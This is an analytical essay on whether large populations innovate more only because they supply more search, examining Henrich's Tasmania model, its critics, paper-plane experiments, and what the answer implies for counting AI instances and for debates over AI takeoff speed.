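# Whether the innovation advantage of large populations is only more computation, and what that means for counting AI systems

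## The claim that a large population is only more search

Cultural evolution is the study of how skills, tools and beliefs change as people learn them from one another. Formal models in this field predict that a large, well-connected population will invent more, and lose less of what it has invented, than a small or scattered one. This prediction does not specify what the extra people contribute. One way to isolate that question is a thought experiment about whether one person who lived and worked for a thousand years would invent as much as a thousand people in one year.

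Suppose one inventor works for a thousand years and a thousand inventors work for one year each, all equally able and starting from the same knowledge. The long-lived inventor can build on centuries of earlier results, while the thousand have only twelve months to learn of one another's findings and build on them. But the thousand bring more varied upbringings to their problems, and a mistaken conviction that would misdirect the single inventor for centuries misdirects only those of them who share it. Their skills are also spread across many people, so one death or lapse of memory rarely destroys any. The single inventor probably does better on problems that require a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, and the thousand do better when there are many unrelated possibilities to try.

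In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a computer running a dog's mind at far above its natural speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" His point was that a faster mind of the same kind is inferior to a better kind of mind. But a thousand dogs would do no better in a year than one dog in a thousand years, so his example reveals little about the effect of population size. It does show that comparing many minds with one faster mind is informative only when the minds on both sides are of the same quality.

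The solitary inventor and the thousand inventors would both inherit most of what they know from cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge that people have built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Its hallmark, according to *Eureka!*, an article on how innovation develops, is that people repeatedly modify a practice or product in ways that make it more complex or more efficient. For example, different people worked out the bicycle's spoked wheel, chain drive, ball bearing and air-filled tyre over many decades, some of these parts for other machines. A child who learns to ride benefits from this work without knowing about it.

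The collective brain is the idea that a society's inventions come more from many connected people learning from each other than from individual cleverness. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, contrast this idea with the "myth of the heroic inventor" and point to how often several people invent the same thing separately, as happened with calculus, the telephone and natural selection. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes such discoveries as arriving "as if available to the field rather than the individual". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an innovation doesn't need a specific innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a specific neuron. But two people who invent the telephone separately duplicate effort, which a single mind that kept a record of its own work would not need to do.

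### The reduction claim as an argument

The reduction claim is that a large population innovates more only because it does more search, so one mind with equal search would match it. Search consists of attempts, and an attempt is one try at copying, improving or inventing something, whoever makes it. Search compute is the total computation used to make and check attempts, whether by one system or many.

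1. Population size helps only by supplying more attempts, more variation among them and safer storage of the results.
2. Engineers can give one AI as much of each.
3. So one AI can match a population.
4. So the number of AI systems matters only as a measure of compute.

The forum essay *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* makes a claim close to premise 1, describing culture as "a multi-brain parallel immortal evolutionary search computation". Many brains supply the variation, their parallel work supplies the attempts, and culture's immortality supplies the storage. The essay does not conclude that one AI could replace all those brains, which would require the remaining steps of the argument.

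Premise 1 fits much of what Henrich and Muthukrishna say about population size. They write that more people are likelier to come up with new ideas and better able to resist the chance loss of rare know-how. Variation comes from what they call cognitive diversity, meaning differences in knowledge and in ways of thinking. But they also list social interconnectedness, which fits premise 1 poorly. On their account, more people are generally better, but interconnectedness has an optimum beyond which further contact slows innovation. The amount of search has no such optimum. Anyone who wants to keep premise 1 has to treat the pattern of contact as something else a single mind could arrange for itself, for instance by keeping its lines of work apart.

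A finding about American patents also challenges the premise. If additional people contributed only additional attempts, larger counties should produce about as many patents per head as smaller ones. Winkler and colleagues, whose work Henrich and Muthukrishna summarise, combined patent and census data for 1880 to 1940 and found that more populous counties produced more innovations per head, with a larger effect where the population was more diverse. Each person's efforts therefore seem to produce more in a larger population, presumably because there are more ideas to combine. A defender of the reduction claim can accommodate this finding by treating what the neighbours know as a kind of memory, since one mind that held all of it would get the same benefit on every attempt. But "safer storage" in premise 1 then has to include ready access to everything that anyone has stored, which is much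 more than protection against loss.

Current systems already offer some support for premise 2. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that intelligence is social by nature and that more powerful AI will come from "composing richer social systems" rather than from building a single colossal mind. Part of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out long stretches of working before they answer. Researchers found that in two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the working resembles a debate among several points of view. By prompting and amplifying that debate, they showed that accuracy on hard problems depends on it. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that even solitary reasoning is a social process. The finding supports the opposite view at least as well, since a single model produced the disagreement without a second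 model. It doesn't establish how much these inner voices differ compared with separate people.

The move from premise 2 to step 3 relies on an unstated assumption that one mind can have all three goods at once. The goods may interfere with each other. A mind that remembers all its earlier attempts may keep making similar ones, so better storage may reduce variation. Step 4 goes further still, because even if one AI *can* match a population, it doesn't follow that numbers make no difference.

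### Three versions of different strength

People who say that a population is "only more search" may mean any of three things. V(C, N) is the expected inventive output of N learners who share a total search compute of C.

The in-principle version of the claim is that one machine could simulate any population. For every budget C and number of learners N, there is some budget C′, possibly far larger than C, with which a single machine does at least as well: V(C′, 1) ≥ V(C, N). The machine runs the first learner briefly, saves its state, does the same for each of the others, passes along their messages to one another, and repeats. This works if a computer can imitate a learner and the machine gets the same outside observations. But the result is nearly irrelevant, because the machine now contains N learners, and its success doesn't show whether N were needed.

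The equal-compute version holds that one mind does at least as well as N minds given the same total computation: V(C, 1) ≥ V(C, N). Only a comparison that gives both sides equal computation can test this. Opinions differ on the likely result. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a proposal for building systems out of many small language models, hypothesizes that on some range of tasks, a population of small models with fixed training beats one large model when both use the same amount of computation for inference. The paper does not yet report a result for this hypothesis.

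The nothing-but-compute version holds that N makes no difference, so V(C, N) = V(C, 1) for every N. Step 4 of the argument needs this version, which is the easiest to refute because one kind of task on which dividing the compute helps or hurts is enough. If single agents regularly beat teams at equal compute, the equal-compute version would be true but the nothing-but-compute version would be false, because dividing the compute would make results worse.

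Evidence for one version is not evidence for the others. That a computer could simulate a crowd tells nobody what the simulation would cost. A single agent's win over a team at equal cost bears on the price of that kind of task, and it cannot show that numbers never matter. (A proof of the nothing-but-compute version would carry the equal-compute version with it, but nobody has one.)

### Models, instances and contexts

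Unlike with people, it is not clear what to count with AI. A model is a large file of numbers produced by training, together with the program that uses them to turn text into more text. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, which is all the text that copy has before it, including its instructions, documents, messages from elsewhere and its own notes so far. Two instances of one model share everything that training put into the file, but nothing from after training unless someone or something passes it from one context to the other.

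OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows how much the possible counts of an AI system can differ. The company reported that a system of AI agents had settled a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, all on the same internal model, which OpenAI replaced with a further trained version during the work. Over the whole Navier–Stokes effort, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments such models write in. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so unless the messages were very long, most of the work happened inside separate contexts. The system could be counted as one model, 10,000 instances, or 130 billion tokens. The token count is the closest of the three to search compute, and if the advantage of a large population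 is nothing but compute, it is the only one that matters.

OpenAI used a population of agents. It gave different groups different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try diverse approaches, and after a while used a separate AI tool to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the others. The group that succeeded had received such guidance. The engineers evidently thought this was worth doing, but we can't tell whether multiple agents were necessary, because the company described no run in which a single agent used the same 130 billion tokens alone.

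Such a run would have taken one instance about a century at the same speed. The proof came about 88 hours after the launch of the first agents, and ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours. (The true figure may well be lower, since OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through.) In this case, the thousand-year inventor is almost a practical possibility. The reduction claim concerns total computation, however long it takes, so a lone instance that reached the same proof after a hundred years would support it. Even then, the number of instances would matter to anyone who needed the proof within a week.

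### The dispute over AI takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and people who expect it disagree about how abrupt it will be. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something gradual, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each technology giving people a starting point for the next.

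Much of the later argument concerns why humans have built spacecraft and chimpanzees, close relatives with brains about a third the size of ours, have not. One explanation is individual intelligence. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping stone and outwitting rivals, and these brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. If a fairly small change in design had so large an effect once, a small change in an AI's design might too. Yudkowsky reasons this way, and the argument is strong, because culture alone is not enough. Ants could not reach the moon however much culture they had.

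The other explanation, which draws on Henrich, credits accumulated culture. Humans pass on their knowledge, and a single human without that inheritance is not very impressive. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, and that once people could pass on their learning, a vast amount of previously wasted effort began to add up. It draws the reassuring conclusion that AI research has no comparable waste to recover, because each leading model uses so much more compute than the last that even perfect reuse of the old compute would bring a much smaller jump than culture brought humans.

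*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes the history. Animals had ways of passing on what they learned, including imitation, long before people did, and in two regions of the monkey brain about a tenth of the neurons respond both to performing an action and to seeing another perform it. If such a large benefit had always been available, it is odd that no other species took advantage of it. The essay suggests that culture was a new search process that started at some point, and that if anything similar can happen among AI systems, a sudden jump is more likely.

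The two explanations are also less separate than the debate suggests. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on work by Lewis and Laland, notes that when the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 percent, the expected length of a chain of transmission doubles. If each copy succeeds with probability p, a chain lasts about 1/(1 − p) steps, which is 10 in the first case and 20 in the second. A slight improvement in individual learners can therefore greatly improve what their culture retains, which makes it hard to attribute the result to one or the other.

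How reassuring the cultural explanation is about AI depends on whether the reduction claim is true. People often count an AI as one person when they argue that, because no individual builds a civilisation alone, an AI somewhat abler than a person would join the economy as one more brilliant colleague. If the equal-compute version of the claim is right, a single system with as much compute as a million researchers would have a society's inventive power, and Henrich's account of human success would be no reason to expect a slow takeoff. If it is wrong, a lone system would be less inventive than its compute suggests, but its developers could run many instances and let them learn from one another. Evans and colleagues expect this plural outcome and warn that planning for a single supreme mind leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". A forecast based only on total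 compute would then be inaccurate, because the pace would also depend on how many instances there were and how well they learned from each other.

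## How population size enters models of cultural evolution

Much of the argument that large populations innovate more goes back to a model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004 to explain how the people of Tasmania could have lost useful tools. A lot of later work extends or criticizes it. The model is simple enough to analyze by hand, which makes it useful for working out what the number of people contributes.

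### Copying the best person, imperfectly

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, starts with N people who practise a skill, such as making fish-hooks. A number z measures how good each person is. In each new round, which may be a season or a generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person from the previous round. They copy imperfectly, so most end up worse than that person, but a few end up better through a lucky mistake or a good guess. In the next round, everyone tries to copy the best of these learners.

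The copying loss, α, is how far the typical learner falls short of the person copied. The copying spread, β, is how widely learners' results scatter around the typical result. When a skill is hard to pick up, α is large, and β is small if learners all make the same mistakes but large if their mistakes differ widely.

Henrich treats each learner's result as a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the worst flood of a year. Its graph is a lopsided hump with a long tail on the right, and here the tail represents the rare learners who surpass their master. If the peak of the hump is at m, the chance that a draw comes out at or below some value x is

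exp(−exp(−(x − m)/β)).

The average draw is m + 0.577β, which is above the peak because the distribution has a long upper tail. Population size enters the model when we calculate how good the best of N learners will be. The chance that all N results are at or below x is the chance above raised to the Nth power. This gives the same expression with the peak moved up by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the best of N draws also follows a Gumbel distribution.

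The change in average skill over one round then follows from a few additions:

1. The present population has an average skill of m + 0.577β.
2. Its best member has an expected skill of m + β(0.577 + ln N).
3. The learners' results peak at α below that person's skill, so their average is the best member's skill minus α plus 0.577β.
4. Subtracting the first average from the new one leaves

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

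The first term pulls skill down and the second pushes it up. They balance at the critical population size,

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

The skill improves each round if the population is larger than N* and decays if it is smaller. For example, N* is about 83 when α = 5 and β = 1.

| Learners | Change in average skill per round | Chance that at least one learner surpasses the master |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.12 | 7% |
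| 83 | about 0 | 43% |
| 1,000 | +2.48 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | +4.79 | almost certain |

A single learner has less than a one per cent chance of surpassing the master, but a group of a thousand almost always includes someone who does. At the critical population size, the best learner surpasses the master in fewer than half of the rounds, but skill holds steady because the occasional gains are larger than the usual shortfalls.

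The formula agrees well with simulation. The textbook chapter *Demography* simulates the model with a spread of 1 and finds critical population sizes of about 639 for α = 7 and 4,806 for α = 9. The formula gives 616 and 4,550.

In the model, skill rises or falls forever at a constant rate, which is plainly unrealistic. Alex Mesoudi, who simulates the model in his tutorial *Model 9*, suggests letting the copying loss α grow as skill improves, since better techniques are harder to learn. A population's skill would then rise until α reached β(0.577 + ln N) and level off there. In that version, N determines how difficult a skill people can maintain, rather than how fast they improve.

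### What the number of learners contributes

Extra learners are useful in this model because each makes another attempt, though only the best attempt matters, since everyone ignores the rest. More attempts also protect against loss. If *every* learner falls at least two units short of the master, the next round has to start from a much worse example. In the earlier case of α = 5 and β = 1, this happens about 61 per cent of the time with ten learners and practically never with a thousand. The protection is valuable because Henrich's learners have no archive, so nobody can go back to the old master's work once a round is over.

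The benefit of a larger population is logarithmic, so it grows very slowly. Each tenfold increase in population adds 2.3β to the change per round, so going from 10 people to 100 adds as much as going from a million to ten million. If copying loss rises with skill, as Mesoudi suggests, a thousand people with β = 1 can maintain a skill with a copying loss of about 7.5, and a million people can maintain one with a loss of only about 14.4.

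The other two quantities have much stronger effects than population size. When β is 1, lowering α by one unit, say through better teaching, helps as much as multiplying the population by 2.7. Doubling β, the spread, does far more. In a population of 1,000 with α = 5, raising β from 1 to 2 lifts the improvement per round from 2.48 to 9.97. Without that change in β, the population would have to grow to about 1.8 million to get the same result. If β is zero, every learner makes the same mistake, so population size makes no difference.

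These three quantities correspond roughly to the three factors that theorists of the collective brain usually name: sociality, copying fidelity and diversity. Sociality is how many others a person can learn from, which is N in the formula. Higher copying fidelity means a lower α. Diversity corresponds to β to the extent that it makes people's attempts differ. Real diversity also lets people combine ideas from different fields, which Henrich's model leaves out because each learner copies only one person.

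The formula seems to support the reduction claim, because N counts draws and the algebra would be the same if one mind made all N and picked the best. But the draws add little without the spread, and the derivation multiplies N chances together, which is valid only if each learner's luck is independent of the others'.

### The Tasmanian case

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago across a land bridge from Australia. The rising sea covered the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit consisted of about 24 items when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal people on the mainland side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds of more specialised tools, including boomerangs, nets, barbed and many-pronged spears, and sewn bark canoes.

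Some of the difference seems to reflect lost technology. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago to 15 to 1 four thousand years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones, plentiful in the older deposits, disappear about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused to eat fish. Meanwhile, their stone tools became somewhat finer.

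Henrich argues that the sea cut the Tasmanians off from the people they had been learning from, which reduced N. The model then predicts that hard skills decay while easy ones survive or even improve. Suppose the pool of learners shrank from 5,000 to 1,000, with β = 1. A skill with α = 9 goes from very slight improvement (+0.09 a round) to steady loss (−1.52), while a skill with α = 7 keeps improving, but more slowly. This counts in the model's favour, because Tasmanian stone tools became finer, which a general decline would not explain. The model also explains why lost skills stayed lost. Someone may well have reinvented the barbed spear, but in a small population the copies would have deteriorated until the invention disappeared again.

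Henrich records several doubts about the evidence himself:

- The archaeologist Everett Bassett argued that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich answers that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones don't, and that a coastal people who never took up fishing would be just as puzzling.
- An old claim that the Tasmanians had lost the ability to make fire is, in his words, "at best" uncertain, since at least some groups could probably do it.
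- His figure for N starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, from which he subtracts children and one sex for each skill to get 1,000, or 800 without the old. Genetic evidence suggests that 4,000 may be too low.

He is more confident that the climate doesn't explain the simple toolkit. The Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place than the Tasmanians and ate similar food, but they had bows, seal nets, barbed fishing spears and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi are a better test because they lived in the tropics, where cold can't explain a simple toolkit. About 5,500 of them occupied two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, their food-getting tools tied with the Tasmanians' as the simplest.

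*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes the Tasmanian record. It argues that bone points are the only artifact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mined and traded ochre. If harder skills survived and an easy one died out, that is the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich had described the same canoes as crude rafts of limited use, so part of the disagreement is about how to judge the objects. But much of his list consists of things the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed". A tool they never had is weaker evidence of decay than one they gave up, so Tasmania is better as an illustration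 of the model than as evidence for it.

### Objections to the assumptions

The Gumbel distribution influences the result because its long tail supplies the exceptional learners. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) replaced it with the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. He saw no reason to expect trained adult archers of one generation to differ as extremely as floods do. Henrich had already tried one other distribution, the logistic, and found the same qualitative result, but its upper tail is nearly as long as the Gumbel's.

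With the bell curve, larger populations still maintain harder skills, and Vaesen accepts that the explanation of Tasmania largely holds. But the effect is weaker, and growth above about 500 people makes only a marginal difference, because very high results are much rarer under a bell curve. Going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 raises the expected best result by 2.3 under the Gumbel distribution with β = 1, but by only about 0.8 under a bell curve of the same overall width. Nobody has measured which curve real skills follow. Henrich hoped archaeologists would estimate α and β by experiment, and until someone does, the exact value of any N* is illustrative.

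Henrich's other strong assumption is that everyone knows who is best and copies that person. He defends it as conservative, because a skill that decays even when people choose their teacher perfectly will surely decay when they choose badly. This is a good argument that loss can happen but a poor one that population size causes it, because the effect of size depends entirely on how learners choose. If they chose teachers at random, the average skill would change by −α + 0.577β for any N, and a hard skill would decay as fast among a million people as among ten.

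Vaesen tested this on a second model, which Powell, Shennan and Thomas built to explain the spread of sophisticated tools and ornaments in the late Stone Age. In that model, children first learn from a parent and then may learn from a more skilled adult, preferring the most skilled. When Vaesen had learners choose the second teacher at random, population size stopped mattering except in very small groups. When he made them prefer the most common level of skill, it stopped mattering altogether. Even with the original preference for skill, groups of 250 and of 1,000 could sustain about the same complexity.

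Vaesen and colleagues cite several field studies of small societies in which people learn most craft skills from their parents, and then in other ways that vary between peoples and between skills. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. He let learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their own parents otherwise, and found that this multiplies the whole formula by p, so change is slower but N* stays the same. However, the formula assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy a parent, because it gives no change when p is zero. If parents are as hard to copy as anyone else, a population that learns only from parents loses its difficult skills at any size.

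That last consequence also helps Henrich's case. People on the Australian mainland kept their nets and boomerangs for thousands of years, so something must have offset the copying losses, either selective copying of good makers or extensive individual practice. Vaesen and colleagues favour practice as a remedy, since a community that loses its most gifted makers can spend more time training the rest. In Henrich's model, practice lowers α. A defender of the model can accept this, but must then admit that a fall in N needn't lead to any loss.

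*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) objects that the model works only if it assumes implausibly high levels of skill. It proposes instead that people add parts to a tool because the parts make it work better, and that they do so where the risks of failure are greater. The rival explanations also differ over what complexity is. Henrich's formula concerns how hard a skill is to copy, but most of the evidence consists of counts of tools or their parts, and a tool with few parts can be hard to make.

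In *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2015, first posted in 2013), Baldini makes a different criticism, which is the most important one for the reduction claim. Henrich's learners can all see the whole population, so N is both the size of the population and the number of people a learner can choose from. But an apprentice who can watch only twenty craftsmen picks the best of those twenty, even in a city of a million. Baldini separated the two numbers mathematically and found that, over a wide range of conditions, population size had little effect on the level of skill a society eventually reaches. The size of each learner's network and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more. A larger population does produce innovations more often and so may reach its final level sooner, but Baldini found this effect small unless innovation is very rare.

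Henrich can reply that he always meant N to be the effective number of interacting learners, which may be larger or smaller than a head count. But Baldini's result still changes what Henrich's formula explains. Much of the apparent benefit of a large population comes from being able to compare many results and copy the good ones accurately. A more recent modelling paper, *Innovation rate and population structure moderate the effect of population size* (Bluet, Osiurak and Reynaud, 2024), points to the same two qualifications.

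### Toolkits and paper planes

The best-known field evidence is Kline and Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), which compared ten fishing and farming societies and found that the larger ones had more complex toolkits. They concluded that groups of equal intelligence may leave very different archaeological remains. Islands suit the question well because their populations have clear boundaries, but ten is a small sample. The study also did not control for specialisation, and larger societies usually have more specialists. A full-time canoe builder gets more practice than a farmer who builds one canoe in his life, so a large island could have better canoes even if Henrich's mechanism played no part.

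Most other comparisons do not support the predicted effect of population size. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 small food-producing societies found the predicted relationship. The other six did not, and in four of those, only environmental risk was associated with complexity. Even where the relationship holds, these studies cannot show whether larger populations have any advantage beyond making more attempts. A larger island has more people making hooks and canoes, so total attempts rise with population, and researchers cannot remove the extra attempts to see whether an advantage remains.

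Experimenters could do that in a laboratory, since they decide how many attempts each group makes. In 2013 Derex and colleagues had groups of different sizes make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in larger groups made better ones. Participants could see how others' products had scored and choose one to study, as Henrich's learners do. But each additional member also made products, so total attempts rose with group size. The result therefore supports Henrich's prediction but also follows from the reduction claim. The same is true of a 2014 experiment on knot-tying and image editing, in which access to more demonstrators helped people keep up a skill, because five demonstrators make five attempts where one makes one.

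Caldwell and Millen got a different result in 2010 with paper planes. Participants studied planes by one, two or three earlier makers and then folded their own, and the number of planes they saw had no effect on how far later planes flew. Fay and colleagues point out that everyone had the same total viewing time, so people who saw three planes had a third as long to study each one as people who saw only one. Fay and colleagues report how many planes each person saw but not how many each group made in total, so their account of the experiment doesn't show what happens when the total number of attempts is held fixed.

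Fay and colleagues repeated the task with 543 students. Each chain ran for eight generations of one, two or four people. Participants had a minute and a half to study each plane from the previous generation, along with its flight distance. They then had five minutes to fold a sheet of paper and three throws, of which the longest counted. In another condition, 31 people worked alone, each building eight planes in succession and studying their previous plane before building the next.

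The larger groups started with the advantages that Henrich's model gives them, since their planes varied more and their best first-generation plane flew further. But only the chains with one person per generation improved reliably, with flight distance rising by 1.21 metres from the first generation to the eighth. The chains with two or four people per generation showed no reliable improvement (+0.22 and −0.23 metres). Total attempts rose with group size here too, from 8 planes per chain to 16 and then 32, so more attempts did not lead to more improvement.

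This is probably because people copied less accurately when they had more to look at. De Kleine, one of the experimenters, rated how alike planes from successive generations looked in photographs, and a second judge rated nearly half of the pairs. Neither knew which condition a plane came from. They saw less resemblance in the larger groups, although people in every condition still copied the better planes more closely. Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes overload working memory, and note that the larger groups folded more complicated planes, which are harder to copy. In terms of Henrich's formula, α is not constant. If each additional example makes copying worse, the loss α can grow faster than β ln N, and adding people then does harm.

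The experiment forced everyone to study every plane, including the bad ones, but outside a laboratory people can ignore bad examples or follow someone with a good reputation. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues agree that such cues might have helped the larger groups, but say they excluded these cues on purpose to isolate the effect of size. Their result is therefore compatible with the one from the virtual fishing nets, where participants could go straight to the best example. Having more people to learn from helps when learners can pick out the good attempts with little effort, but can hinder them otherwise.

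Only one comparison in this work comes close to holding the number of attempts fixed. Students who worked alone made eight planes each, the same number as a chain of eight people with one per generation. They did about as well as the chain, improving by 1.38 metres against its 1.21. Fay and colleagues advise caution because the solitary students gained practice from building eight planes, while each chain member built only one. But continuous experience is part of what a single mind offers, so for the reduction claim, practice is mostly an effect the comparison should measure rather than a flaw in it.

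## One mind that makes as many attempts and keeps every result

N in Henrich's formula only counts draws, so one person could make several of them. Henrich allows the learners to be the same people from one season to the next, so a learner can be an experienced toolmaker trying again. He also compares the effect of N to that of sample size in archaeology, where a larger collection of finds tends to contain more kinds of object. A larger sample contains more extreme results whether one person or many people collect it.

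A defender of the reduction claim can therefore imagine one mind that makes all N fish-hooks and picks the best. If it has the same copying loss α and copying spread β as the N learners, and its luck is independent across attempts, its best hook will on average be exactly as good as theirs.

Experimenters sometimes also substitute one person for a group. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* argues that, for certain tasks, researchers can infer what a chain of people learning from one another would have achieved by testing one person many times on earlier solutions of varying quality. In *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission*, a study of how people reproduce sequences, participants who worked alone for 300 trials also became more accurate, although fatigue and rest breaks may have affected the result. The study suggests a further test in which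 each person in a chain of five does twice as many trials as each person in a chain of ten, which would halve the number of people but keep the total number of attempts the same.

### Memory removes the threshold

Unlike Henrich's learners, a single mind can keep its old result unless a new one beats it. Henrich did not work out this case. The calculation below extends his model and is not a published result.

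Let X be the amount by which the best of N new attempts exceeds the old best. X is negative if they all fall short. In Henrich's model,

chance that X is at most x = exp(−A exp(−x/β)), where A = N exp(−α/β).

When successes are rare, A is very nearly the number of attempts out of N that should beat the old best. A mind without memory has to accept X even when it is negative, and the average of X is Henrich's −α + β(0.577 + ln N). A mind with memory gains X when X is positive and otherwise stays where it was. To find its average gain, we add up the chances that X exceeds each positive value x:

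expected gain per round = ∫₀^∞ [1 − exp(−A exp(−x/β))] dx.

Substituting u = A exp(−x/β) gives

expected gain per round = β Ein(A), where Ein(A) = ∫₀^A (1 − exp(−u))/u du.

In the earlier case of α = 5 and β = 1, a mind that makes ten attempts per round has A = 0.067 and an expected gain of about 0.07, whereas ten learners without memory lose 2.12. With 83 attempts, Henrich's critical population size, the gain is 0.49 with memory and zero without it. With 1,000 attempts, the gain is 2.485 either way, because at least one attempt almost always beats the old result, so the mind rarely needs to keep it.

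Memory therefore removes the critical population size, since a mind that never goes backwards makes some progress with any number of attempts. But it doesn't make attempts less valuable. When A is small, Ein(A) is almost equal to A, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the gain. When A is large, Ein(A) approaches 0.577 + ln A, as in Henrich's formula.

Computer scientists have found a similar pattern in evolutionary algorithms, programs that search by making randomly altered copies of candidate solutions and selecting the good ones. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) examines the difference between selecting from the copies alone and letting the parents compete too. Antipov, Doerr and Yang (2019), in *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA*, cite a result that resembles Henrich's threshold. If a program discards the parents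 and makes fewer than about 2.7 copies per parent, the expected time to a solution grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With many more copies, discarding the parents hardly matters, because equally good solutions almost certainly reappear among the copies.

### A thousand attempts in sequence

A mind with memory can also start each attempt from the best result so far, instead of making a batch of attempts from the same starting point. For α = 5 and β = 1, each attempt has an expected gain of Ein(exp(−5)), or 0.0067. The expected total gain from a thousand attempts in sequence is about 6.7, compared with 2.5 for a thousand from the same starting point. The table gives the total change in skill for different ways of arranging the same thousand attempts.

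| Arrangement | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 1,000 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 10 rounds of 100 | +1.8 | +5.8 |
| 100 rounds of 10 | −212 | +6.6 |
| 1,000 rounds of 1 | −4,423 | +6.7 |

(The large negative numbers simply mean that the skill would disappear.)

About seven attempts in a thousand succeed in either case. When all thousand start from the same hook, the mind can keep only the best of the seven, which is about 2.5 units better than the original. In a sequence, each success improves on the previous one by about one unit, and the improvements add up. Within the model, this gives the inventor who works for a thousand years a large advantage.

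Most of that advantage remains when a moderate number of attempts run in parallel. Ten rounds of a hundred attempts each achieve more than four fifths of the gain from a full sequence, and take a hundredth of the time if each round's attempts run simultaneously. Evolutionary algorithms that keep their best result behave similarly. According to *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023), making a moderate number of copies at once typically takes no more total work than making them one at a time, but the total work increases significantly beyond a cut-off.

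The calculation favours the single mind partly because of what it assumes:

- Difficulty never rises. The copying loss α is the same for a crude hook as for an excellent one.
- There are no dead ends, so the mind can always improve further on its best result. With decoy solutions in the way, a program that always keeps its best can be exponentially slower than one that doesn't, according to *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (2024).
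- Time is free. A sequence of a thousand attempts takes a thousand times as long as one simultaneous round.
- The mind judges every result correctly. If it mistakes a bad hook for a good one, it will build on the bad one.

Rising difficulty alone could remove the whole advantage of working in sequence, which exists only if difficulty rises more slowly than skill. Suppose each unit of skill adds one unit to α. A better hook is then a better starting point, but harder to copy by the same amount. The next attempt therefore has the same chance of reaching any given quality as it would have had from the original hook, and a thousand attempts in sequence gain 2.485, the same as a thousand side by side.

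Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011) examines the ceiling that a rising α puts on a population's skill. His learners have no memory beyond the previous generation. At the level where his population stops improving, a population that kept its best result would still gain about 0.49β per round, with smaller and smaller gains after that. Rising difficulty would thus slow a mind with a good memory but never quite stop it.

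### Where new results come from

Henrich's learners improve through lucky errors and occasional experiments, so perfect copying would end their progress. α and β would both be zero, and every new hook would be identical to the old one. If copying is nearly perfect, so that α and β fall to a tenth of their earlier values, the gain from 1,000 attempts also falls to a tenth, from 2.485 to about 0.25. A computer's ability to store a design exactly therefore does not produce innovation, and a mind that relies on it must produce variation in some other way.

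But exact storage makes variation much safer. People who copy by hand risk losing the design each time they try something new. A mind with a perfect record wastes only the attempt, so it can use bolder methods. Suppose it switches to one with α = 10 and β = 3, which usually fails badly but occasionally succeeds by a wide margin. Without memory, a lone learner using this method would lose an average of 8.3 units per attempt, compared with 4.4 under the original method. With memory, the bold method gains about 0.11 per attempt, about sixteen times as much as the original.

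This may require very little understanding. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports experiments in which solutions improved over successive groups of participants, although nobody correctly understood why the better ones worked. Selectively copying successful solutions was enough. That favours the reduction claim, because a single mind can easily keep the best result.

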